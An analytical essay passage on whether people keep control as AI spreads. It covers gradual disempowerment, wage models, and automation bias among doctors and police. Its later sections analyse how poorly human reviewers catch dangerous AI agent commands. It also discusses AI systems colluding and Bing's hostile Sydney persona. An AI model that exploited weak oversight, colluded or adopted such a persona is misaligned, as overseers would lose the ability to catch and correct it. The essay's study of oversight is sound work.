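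The tracing condition also requires only one responsible person. An official who understood a national benefits system perfectly and answered for everything it did could satisfy the condition on behalf of millions of people who had no say in the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this, since they call meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good for society. Shneiderman wants independent bodies, such as regulators and insurers, to watch over the organisations that use AI.

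Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy matter far more than the danger of a machine that escapes control. They want governments to make society more resilient, partly by preventing a few organisations from gaining too much power over AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens says that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that technical progress on making AI follow human intentions is urgent.

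Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy for society-wide harms depends more on politics than on the design of any one system. A well-placed officer can correct the cleaner's record, but she can't decide how much the country should spend on housing or how hard it should look for fraud. To stay in command, people in general would need influence over those decisions too, and some researchers fear that they will gradually lose it even while every system has a competent human supervisor.

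## Whether machine systems would keep people as parts or replace them

A brain needs its synapses, but a large automated system might not need people, either to run it or to serve it, if machines came to do human work better and more cheaply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the fullest case that people would then lose their influence bit by bit. The loss it describes could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

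### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think people keep the economy, culture and the state roughly on their side partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly just by being necessary. An army without soldiers or a company without workers can't do anything. It is easy to underrate how much this second kind of influence achieves, because nobody has ever seen a modern society that didn't need people.

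People do most of the work in the economy and use their wages to buy most of what it produces. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Someone who wants a coffee can buy one because she has wages to spend and because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all want to earn a living. If AI did the work, her wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what she wanted.

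Competition could push firms to replace people with machines whether or not their owners liked it. Expectations could speed up the change, since a student who expects AI to do accounting soon has little reason to train as an accountant, which leaves firms with fewer accountants to hire. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

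Culture has also depended on people to pass it on. A sect that starves its members tends to disappear with them, which limits how much harm a lasting belief can do. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote and passed on much of what people read, or wrote mainly for one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts became training data for later models, and other companies' models could then behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney is weak evidence that a culture could persist without people, because people did much of the spreading and AI companies now usually adjust their products to suppress the character.

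Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lived off the profits of AI to a rentier state, which has less need to please its citizens because its income comes from something like oil. Such a government could also use AI to spot unrest early, and use automated weapons instead of soldiers. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. This suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes if people build them before that need ends.

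### How a loss in one area could spread

Laws, markets and public opinion often restrain one another, but a failure in one can also weaken the others. Suppose voters persuade a government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The payments make up for lost wages, but they leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them. If it later cut the payments, citizens would have no work to withhold in protest. The companies could meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying against the tax, much as tobacco companies used theirs for decades to influence laws and public attitudes.

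If one country alone kept people in jobs that machines did better, its economy and army might fall behind those of other countries. The most powerful countries could then be those whose citizens had the least influence.

A careful officer who reviews fraud flags at a benefits agency wouldn't prevent any of this, because the danger comes from a government's incentives rather than its software's mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, making democratic processes faster and more representative, and developing AI delegates to bargain on people's behalf. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

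### Whether people would really lose control

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the argument is clever but is "very far from convinced" by it. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, he asks when people were ever in control. He expects many different people to own AI, which would create checks and balances, and points out that developers were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money. An individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against her, but societies rarely unite this way. Cowen thinks people in general would lose power only if AI systems colluded, and he doubts that systems in China and America would do so.

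The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who didn't work on the original paper, replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the argument doesn't assume collusion. He expects many owners to let their AI systems act alone because supervision causes delays. He also expects owners who insist on supervising to lose business to those who don't.

Mowshowitz is right that the argument doesn't assume a conspiracy. Cashiers can lose their jobs without shops conspiring to replace them. Cowen's example of the lone individual is also less reassuring than he suggests, because her safety depends partly on the people around her. A society that mistreated individuals at will would frighten the workers and voters it relied on, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that relies on nobody. Cowen's point about ownership is strong, though, because people who own the machines can collect the income even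 if nobody needs their work.

Pensioners are perhaps a better counterexample. Most of them don't work, yet many rich countries treat them generously, partly because they vote. So a government's need for labour can't be the only reason it looks after its citizens. A defender of the argument could reply that younger people's work pays for the pensions, and that younger voters support them because they expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has yet been able to observe how a government would treat its citizens if none of them worked.

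Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedbacks that make matters worse. He expects people to organise, protest and fight over AI, possibly long before it could replace them. Beliefs alone can change the outcome, as when a sound bank fails because enough customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from people expecting very advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself. He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people wouldn't notice and resist. They answer that AI would already have weakened people's means of resisting. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on whether people resist while workers can still strike.

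It also matters whether people could reverse the change. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic way to restore their influence. Handing decisions to AI isn't permanent disempowerment if people can still overrule it, switch to something else or change the rules. A city that replaced its bus planners with AI could probably hire them back a year later, but after 20 years they would have retired and nobody new would have trained for the job.

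### What comparative advantage does for wages

The theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries, gives economists a reason to doubt that machines would leave people with nothing to do. It implies that employing people can be profitable even if machines are better at every task.

Suppose a company can rent a server for $20 an hour, and AI running on it can write 20 contracts or plan 10 delivery rounds in that time. An employee takes an hour to write one contract or plan one round. The server is much faster at both, but it could write two contracts in the time it takes to plan a round, while she could write only one. So she should plan rounds and leave the contracts to the server.

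She has a job because of comparative advantage, but it doesn't determine her wage. Each round she plans saves six minutes of server time, worth $2. The company gains by employing her for less than $2 an hour, but it would rent more server time instead if her wage were any higher. If better software let the server plan 20 rounds an hour, her maximum pay would fall to $1 an hour.

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model of the whole economy on this idea. He defines artificial general intelligence as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. He then asks what happens as computing power keeps growing. For each type of work, his starting equation is:

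X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work done, L is the amount people do, and Q is the computing power used for the work. α is the computing power needed to match one unit of human work. If a unit of computing power is worth A, nobody will pay a person more than A × α for a unit of work. In the example, A is $20 for an hour of server time and α is a tenth of an hour, so the limit is $2 per unit of work.

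People who can do several kinds of work should choose the kind that would take a machine the most computing power. If the delivery planner could also repair vans, and a robot needed $35 worth of computing power and energy for an hour of repairs, the limit on her pay would rise to $35 an hour.

Restrepo explains why AI wouldn't leave any essential job entirely to people. If servers only wrote contracts and people only planned deliveries, adding servers would produce more contracts but about the same number of deliveries. An economy that needs both can't keep growing like that, so servers would have to plan deliveries too. Restrepo calls such essential work "bottleneck" work, and his examples include producing energy and feeding people. He thinks people might keep some "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality, which the economy could grow without. But the cost of the computing needed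 to do that work would limit pay there as well, since companies would automate it if wages rose above that cost.

Workers' share of income would fall towards zero even if their wages didn't fall at all. Suppose 1,000 planners each earn the full $2 an hour while companies add more servers at the same rent:

| Servers | Value of server time per hour | Planners' total pay per hour | Planners' share of income |
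|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $18,000 | $2,000 | 10% |
| 9,000 | $180,000 | $2,000 | 1.1% |
| 90,000 | $1,800,000 | $2,000 | 0.1% |

This doesn't necessarily make workers poor. In Restrepo's model, total wages buy at least as much as they did before the change, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. The wider economy has to offer workers as a whole at least that much. If the normal wage became $2 an hour, that $2 would have to buy far more than it does today. Some people could still lose, such as a planner who used to earn $30 an hour because few others had her skills.

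However, the people in that zone would need land and energy, and they might have to bid against data centres for both. Restrepo concedes that his argument breaks down if such resources are scarce, but he replies that AI would help to expand the supply and that people own the land. Many people own no land, though, and the difference between his fairly hopeful result and the harsher outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends largely on who owns the land, the power stations and the servers.

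### How soon the limit on pay would matter

Restrepo describes an end state that an economy could take a long time to reach. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, point out that many tasks would cost far more to do with AI than with people. They cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, such as checking goods for faults. It found that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

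Chips are also improving more slowly. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly gain in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while better hardware contributed only a 45-fold gain. If algorithms keep improving, the slowdown in chip improvement might therefore delay automation less than one would expect.

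They are also less sure than Restrepo that workers would gain. He compares an economy with no AI to one with full automation, but people today start from somewhere in between. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI companies might also become powerful enough to change the rules so that workers no longer receive the full value of what they produce.

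Rising wages wouldn't show that people were safe from replacement. Kulveit and colleagues plot a simple model in which wages first grow and then collapse before machines can do everything. At first, machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but later too many people compete for too few tasks. They based the model on simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). In Korinek and Suh's analysis, some work may always be beyond machines if human tasks can be endlessly complex. But if their complexity has a limit, perhaps because the brain has finite computing power, automation could reach it in a finite time.

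### People as slow parts

Some writers expect people to be too slow to make good components. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. In the game Twenty Questions, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, worth one bit each, can pick out one thing from about a million. Someone who takes a few seconds to think of that thing has therefore produced about 20 bits, at a rate of at most 10 bits a second.

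*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only information that changes the result of a task. A typist conveys information by choosing a key, but not by pressing it harder or blinking between letters. The New York Times (2024) reports that the two researchers calculated a rate of 4.9 bits a second for a Mongolian memory champion who recited 1,467 numbers. By contrast, the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei questioned whether the two researchers had captured the whole flow of information. This doubt matters for physical work, because someone on a ladder constantly makes small movements to keep her balance, and it is hard to tell which ones change the result.

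*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* repeats a half-joking prediction that typing through a very advanced implant might convey language about as quickly as a phone call. If that is roughly right, connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much faster. A machine network that used people mainly to carry signals would do better to replace them with cables.

But a small signal can be hard to produce. A chess player typically has a few dozen legal moves, and naming one takes about five bits, though choosing a good one can take years of practice. The 10-bit estimate describes how quickly people can express their choices, not how cheaply a machine could make equally good ones. In Restrepo's model, that machine cost would limit people's pay. So a system might still use people for their judgement, even if they were too slow for their speed to be useful.

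### Whether people and AI work better together

People will probably compete with other people who use AI before they compete with AI working alone, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026). If people using AI produce work more cheaply, they could win even when their work reflects human values less well. People could then lose influence even while still holding every job.

Such teams may not last. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. The teams usually did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone, perhaps because people didn't know when to trust it. Teams did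 better at creating things such as text and images than at making decisions.

Those experiments used AI systems that are now old. In a trial published in October 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those who couldn't scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors had no special training in using GPT-4. It also worked from case notes that people had written, so the trial doesn't show that it could replace a doctor in a clinic. Both studies suggest that better AI could make people less useful as partners, unless they learn which of its answers to question.

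The AI companies' own figures support both possibilities. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. People were therefore still very much needed, although the figure doesn't distinguish brief corrections from interventions that saved the task. It also excludes failed tasks, some of which might have succeeded with more help.

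Anthropic reported the same month that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution, but such a large rise in six months would be important even if the ratings were somewhat generous. It suggests that at least one company is moving people from doing research to supervising it, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that supervisors will always improve the work.

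### Software that hires people

If AI systems still need people for physical tasks, one would expect them to start hiring people. RentAHuman, a website whose homepage says "AI needs your body", opened on 1 February 2026 to let them do this. An AI agent can search for workers by location and price, book one to collect a parcel or photograph a building, and release the payment once the worker sends proof.

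Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* that the site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. But when they collected all the publicly visible tasks on 20 February, they found only 303. Some tasks asked for hundreds of workers, so there were 12,049 places in total, about one for every 45 registered workers. The median payment was $25 per worker.

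It is unclear how many of the tasks came from AI agents. Of the tasks, 204 came through a browser and the other 99 through channels meant for software. Some of the 99 showed other signs of automation, such as many similar tasks appearing in a quick burst. But a person can use those channels too, and an AI agent can operate a browser, so agents may have posted more or fewer than 99. The site labelled nearly all the posters as human, including everyone who used the software channels, so workers couldn't tell whether a person or an AI agent was hiring them.

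Becher (2026) reports in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that RentAHuman had about 590,000 registered workers by 11 March, and that one of its founders said people had completed at least 5,500 jobs. Becher also describes a *Wired* journalist who found no proper work there even after he cut his rate to $5 an hour. The journalist reported that people were closely directing some of the supposedly independent agents to promote their own AI start-ups.

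RentAHuman shows that software can hire people, but it had more workers than tasks, so there is little sign so far that software needs many of them. That may be because few AI agents yet have money or permission to spend it, in which case demand could grow quickly. It may also be because companies that want a parcel collected already have couriers.

### The uses of people most likely to last

People seem likely to keep doing physical work for longer than desk work. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, can take far more computing power than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's equations. If essential physical tasks need enough computing power, people go on doing them for a long time and keep a share of the growing income. This could continue indefinitely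 if computing power stopped growing or if machines could never do some of the tasks.

That would also support Stock's claim that people are too useful for a superintelligence to discard, but only while people cost less than robots. Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually control whatever machinery they need. An electrician's job may therefore be safer than an accountant's, but not permanently safe.

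Legal responsibility gives employers a different reason to keep people. A company may need someone to sign a bridge design or a medical report because the law requires a named professional who can lose her licence. Her job doesn't depend on being better than the machine, so progress in AI wouldn't end it automatically. But the company might give her no time to check the work and keep her only to take the blame, a role known as a "moral crumple zone".

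People may care who makes a decision as well as whether it is correct. A defendant might accept a verdict from 12 jurors but reject the same verdict from a program that makes fewer mistakes. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about sport, where human effort is part of what spectators pay to see. Restrepo doubts that the human touch will protect many jobs, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it wasn't human. He is probably right about medicine, where most patients mainly want to get well. His argument is less convincing for courts and parliaments, whose authority comes partly from the people who sit in them. He himself lists judicial work among the jobs that might stay human.

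I think legitimacy is the most durable of these reasons, because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. But it would protect only a few jobs, and voters would have to keep caring about it. A parliament that passed whatever an AI system drafted would still have human members, but they would have little influence.

### What would settle the question

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of income, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major business decisions are made mainly by AI. They would also measure how much popular writing and art people create, and how complex laws have become. These measures would show whether people's roles were shrinking, but not whether the systems could operate without people.

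Companies could test more directly whether AI would replace people or keep them as parts of the system. They could give similar tasks to people, to AI, and to teams of both, and repeat the comparison whenever they adopted a new model. If AI alone matched the teams on a growing range of tasks, at lower cost, replacement would look more likely. A lasting role for people would look more likely if they kept improving the teams' results as the models got better. The companies would need to record what each human intervention achieved, and someone outside the company should judge the results.

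It would help to know how many tasks on sites like RentAHuman come from agents that chose to hire someone without being told to, and how many workers those agents hire again. Political scientists could compare regions where labour's share of income has fallen with similar regions where it hasn't, to see whether governments have become less responsive to voters.

Organisations could also test whether they can still take work back from AI. A hospital might run one ward without AI for a week each year, with the systems on standby in case of danger, and record which tasks its staff could no longer do.

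## Whether a person in the loop controls the outcome

Unlike a synapse in a brain, a person who supervises an AI system can usually stop it. But if she approves everything, the system does what it would have done without her. To control the outcome, she has to notice when something is wrong and act on it. Researchers have measured how often people do this in control rooms, hospitals, police stations and software work.

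### Why watching a machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a factory or power station can make its operators' work harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators, who usually have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Experiments going back to 1950 suggest that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep a good watch on something that hardly ever changes. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor it instead, but then somebody must notice if the alarm breaks. A traditional way to keep operators alert was to make them write down the readings, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

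A machine can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a water pump starts to leak and its controller runs it faster to keep the pressure steady. The pressure gauge looks normal until the pump can't go any faster, and by then the operator has little time to respond. In plants that people ran by hand, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that. The user of an AI agent is in a similar position when the agent asks her to approve a command partway through a task she hasn't followed.

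A plant may install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operators do, and then ask the operators to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this job impossible. The computer may weigh more information than the operators can, and faster, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This is a serious problem when checking a decision takes as much skill as making it, but checking often takes less. A traveller who couldn't plan a rail journey across Europe may still see at once that her itinerary ends in the wrong city.

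Bainbridge also saw no point in having a computer tell a person which switch to press. The operator would be only a transducer, a device that turns one signal into another, and the computer could use a more reliable one.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of later experiments, found that people become complacent about a machine when other work competes for their attention. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking other evidence, leads people to miss problems the machine didn't flag or to follow its advice when it is wrong. Both experts and beginners make these mistakes, and training doesn't reliably prevent them.

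Neglecting a reliable machine can be reasonable. If one machine fails every hour and another fails once a year, an operator watching both should spend most of her time on the first. But she will then be paying almost no attention to the second on the day it fails. As AI becomes more reliable, the people who supervise it are likely to pay less attention to it for the same reason.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

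Some of the best recent experiments on automation bias come from medicine, because researchers can give doctors wrong advice about imaginary patients and score their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically.

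Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Nobody had to read the suggestions, but about 70 per cent of physicians in both groups did, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group received flawed suggestions in only half of its cases, so a wrong suggestion probably lowered the score on that case by more than the average difference.

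However, the trial had no group that worked without AI. The physicians with flawed suggestions may have scored lower partly because the errors misled them, which is automation bias, and partly because they lacked the good advice that the others received.

A Spanish study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), separates the two effects better. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but in some of them the doctor couldn't see its suggestions. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8 per cent of the time if they couldn't.

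Much of what looks like deference may therefore come from doctors and the AI misreading the same symptoms. The study was too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the remaining 17-point gap. Overall, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant's help, compared with 62.3 per cent without it. But one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and the unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up, though they could in a real surgery.

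Other experiments found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3 per cent correctly when it was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong.

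This experiment also compared good advice with bad. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Some of the effect therefore seems to be real automation bias.

Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics, where some specialists had help from a chatbot that had assessed the patient beforehand. A classifier did little better than guessing at identifying which clinical notes came from consultations where the chatbot had helped, so the doctors evidently didn't just copy its assessments. But the notes would look the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and they don't show how many of its mistakes the doctors would have caught.

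### A risk score that police rarely change

Records of real decisions can show how often officials overrule a machine. Spain's VioGén system, in use since 2007, helps police protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer asks the woman a fixed set of questions, and a program uses the answers to rate her risk on a scale that goes up to "extreme". Officers discreetly check on women at the lowest levels from time to time and give those at the highest an alarm button.

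Officers can change the score, but they keep it about 95 per cent of the time, according to officials quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the same figure to a 2014 study, so later reports may be repeating that study's result.

The 95 per cent figure also appears in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms. It concludes that the decision is effectively left to the program. The auditors also found that officers raise scores even less often when they feel overworked, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Spain's interior ministry, which had refused to let Eticas see its data, dismissed the audit because it rested on only 31 interviews, compared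 with more than five million risk assessments. This is a reasonable objection to the finding about overwork, but the 95 per cent figure doesn't depend on those interviews.

Of 98 killings that a judicial review examined, 55 were of women whose risk VioGén had scored as negligible or low. If most women receive low scores, many of the deaths will be among them even if the program predicts violence fairly well, so these figures alone don't show that the officers should have trusted it less. The ministry could test whether officers would do better than the program by having some of them record their own assessment before they see the score, then comparing both with what happens afterwards.

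The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, after officials faced questions about how well it worked, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

### Approving an AI agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents may get dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests, but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them for whole tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

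Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is unsurprising. To see whether people notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the firm recorded each tester's answer.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

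Anthropic also reports that the testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed. If the testers and the automated check had both reviewed every command, and either could stop it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent. Adding a person would have raised the share caught by little more than half a percentage point over the automated check alone.

Anthropic had an interest in these results, because it sells Claude Code and published them while announcing that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default for most of its paid plans. It also reports that its business customers produce about 25 per cent more code changes with the check. The testers worked on a practice project, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own files, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. It would also help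 to know how many harmless commands the check blocks, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

Figures from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. These figures are harder to interpret because one of Anthropic's models graded the sessions and because people may choose different settings for different kinds of work.

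Even if the true catch rate were three times as high, the testers would have missed most of the dangerous commands. They were in the loop, but most of them passed commands along much as a synapse passes along a signal. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would make the automated check the default in most of its Claude apps too, so many more people will be asked only about exceptions.

### Power held and power used

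Someone who approves 97 per cent of requests still has the power to refuse all of them. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed a way to measure such power in 2005. They called it "empowerment" and defined it as the maximum information that an agent's choices can carry into what it later senses. For a reviewer, we can use the outcome of the request instead:

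E = max I(A; S)

A is the reviewer's answer and S is the outcome. Their mutual information, I(A; S), measures how much knowing her answer reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all possible mixes of approvals and refusals. The result is in bits, and a yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely.

If a reviewer's refusal always stops the action, she has 1 bit of power per decision, because her answer determines whether the action happens. If her answer has no effect, she has none. If her refusal stops the action only half the time, at random, she has about 0.32 bits.

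How much of this power she uses depends on how her answers vary. If she approves a share p of requests, her answers can convey at most:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At an approval rate of 97 per cent, this comes to 0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06, or about 0.19 bits per decision, less than a fifth of the one bit available to her. The table shows the same calculation for the other rates, counting only whether a person accepted what the machine proposed.

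| Decision | Share accepted | Most information conveyed per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests in Claude Code | 97% | 0.19 bits |
| VioGén risk scores | 95% | 0.29 bits |
| Plans in Claude Code | 61% | 0.96 bits |

A low figure doesn't prove that the oversight is bad. Suppose three people each review 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful:

| Reviewer | Requests rejected | Harmful requests caught | Information conveyed per decision |
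|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every request well | 30 | 30 | 0.19 bits |
| Rejects 3% at random | 30 | About 1 | 0.19 bits |
| Tosses a coin | About 500 | About 15 | 1 bit |

If information is calculated from the approval rate alone, the best reviewer conveys no more than one who rejects requests at random at the same rate, and far less than one who tosses a coin. The approval rate can't show whether her refusals match the harmful requests, which is what matters. Anthropic's experiment is more informative than its 97 per cent figure alone because the right response to the testers' dangerous command was known.

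Airports use a similar method when they add fake images of weapons to the X-rays that screeners check, which also gives the screeners something to find. Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the machine fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. A planted case should harm that trust less if the supervisor explains it straight afterwards.

Power can also have an effect without anyone using it. A president may veto very few bills because the legislature doesn't bother to pass the ones she would veto. Similarly, a company's programmers might make an agent more cautious because they know its users can refuse its requests. The users would then have some control over its behaviour even if they approved every one.

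The measure also treats all decisions as equally important. A person's answers to a hundred permission requests can convey about 19 bits, while their answer to a single plan can convey at most one. But the plan may determine the purpose of all hundred commands, so a person who reads only the plan might well have more control over the result than one who answers every request.

### How many reviewers 30,000 agents would need

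In September 2026 Anthropic gave a figure of 30,000 agents. If 30,000 agents each asked for approval once an hour, and each review took 20 seconds, an hour's requests would take about 167 hours to review, so about 167 people would have to be reviewing at any time. If the agents worked day and night and each reviewer worked 40 hours a week, the company would need about 700 reviewers, without allowing for breaks.

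A company with 30,000 agents could probably afford to hire hundreds of people to review the agents' requests, but it would gain very little control. Each reviewer would see 180 requests an hour and get through the first 50 in less than 17 minutes. After their first 50 requests, Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in 20.

It could give them more time or fewer requests:

| Arrangement | Requests people review per hour | Time for each | Reviewers needed at any time |
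|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, quickly | 30,000 | 20 seconds | 167 |
| Everything, carefully | 30,000 | 10 minutes | 5,000 |
| One request in 100, carefully | 300 | 10 minutes | 50 |

The last arrangement needs the fewest people and gives them time to read, but 29,700 requests an hour would go ahead without a person seeing them. Whoever wrote the rule that picks out the other 300 would control those 29,700. The company's staff would keep much of that control if they wrote the rule, checked random samples of what it let through and could change it. If they accepted whatever rule came with the product, its maker would have most of the control.

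Careful review also slows the work down. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. It mentions Amdahl's law, which implies that once one stage of a job becomes very fast, the slow stages determine how long the whole job takes. If writing a piece of code takes an hour and reviewing it takes another, a machine that writes it instantly can only halve the total. Any further time savings have to come from the review, so managers who want more speed will be tempted to cut it.

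### Arrangements that leave people more control

People seem to do better when they make a few important decisions than when they make many trivial ones. The best sign is that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission requests. This shows that they pay attention to plans but not that they catch dangerous ones, since they may reject many plans because they wanted something different. The fall in the testers' catch rate from 17 to 5 per cent is more direct evidence against asking too often, although boredom with the study could explain some of the fall. Bainbridge saw the same problem with alarms in control rooms, where too many flashing red lights confuse the operators.

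People in the loop also need time to think. In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, complacency appeared when people had several tasks to do at once, and the audit in Spain linked overwork to fewer changes of score. The plant operators Bainbridge described needed up to half an hour to understand the state of a plant. These findings don't show how much extra time a reviewer of AI decisions needs, and extra time helps little if the reviewer has nothing to check the machine's answer against.

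The evidence is stronger for giving people independent information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three pieces of advice contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate its advice was likely to be, based on the average of ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

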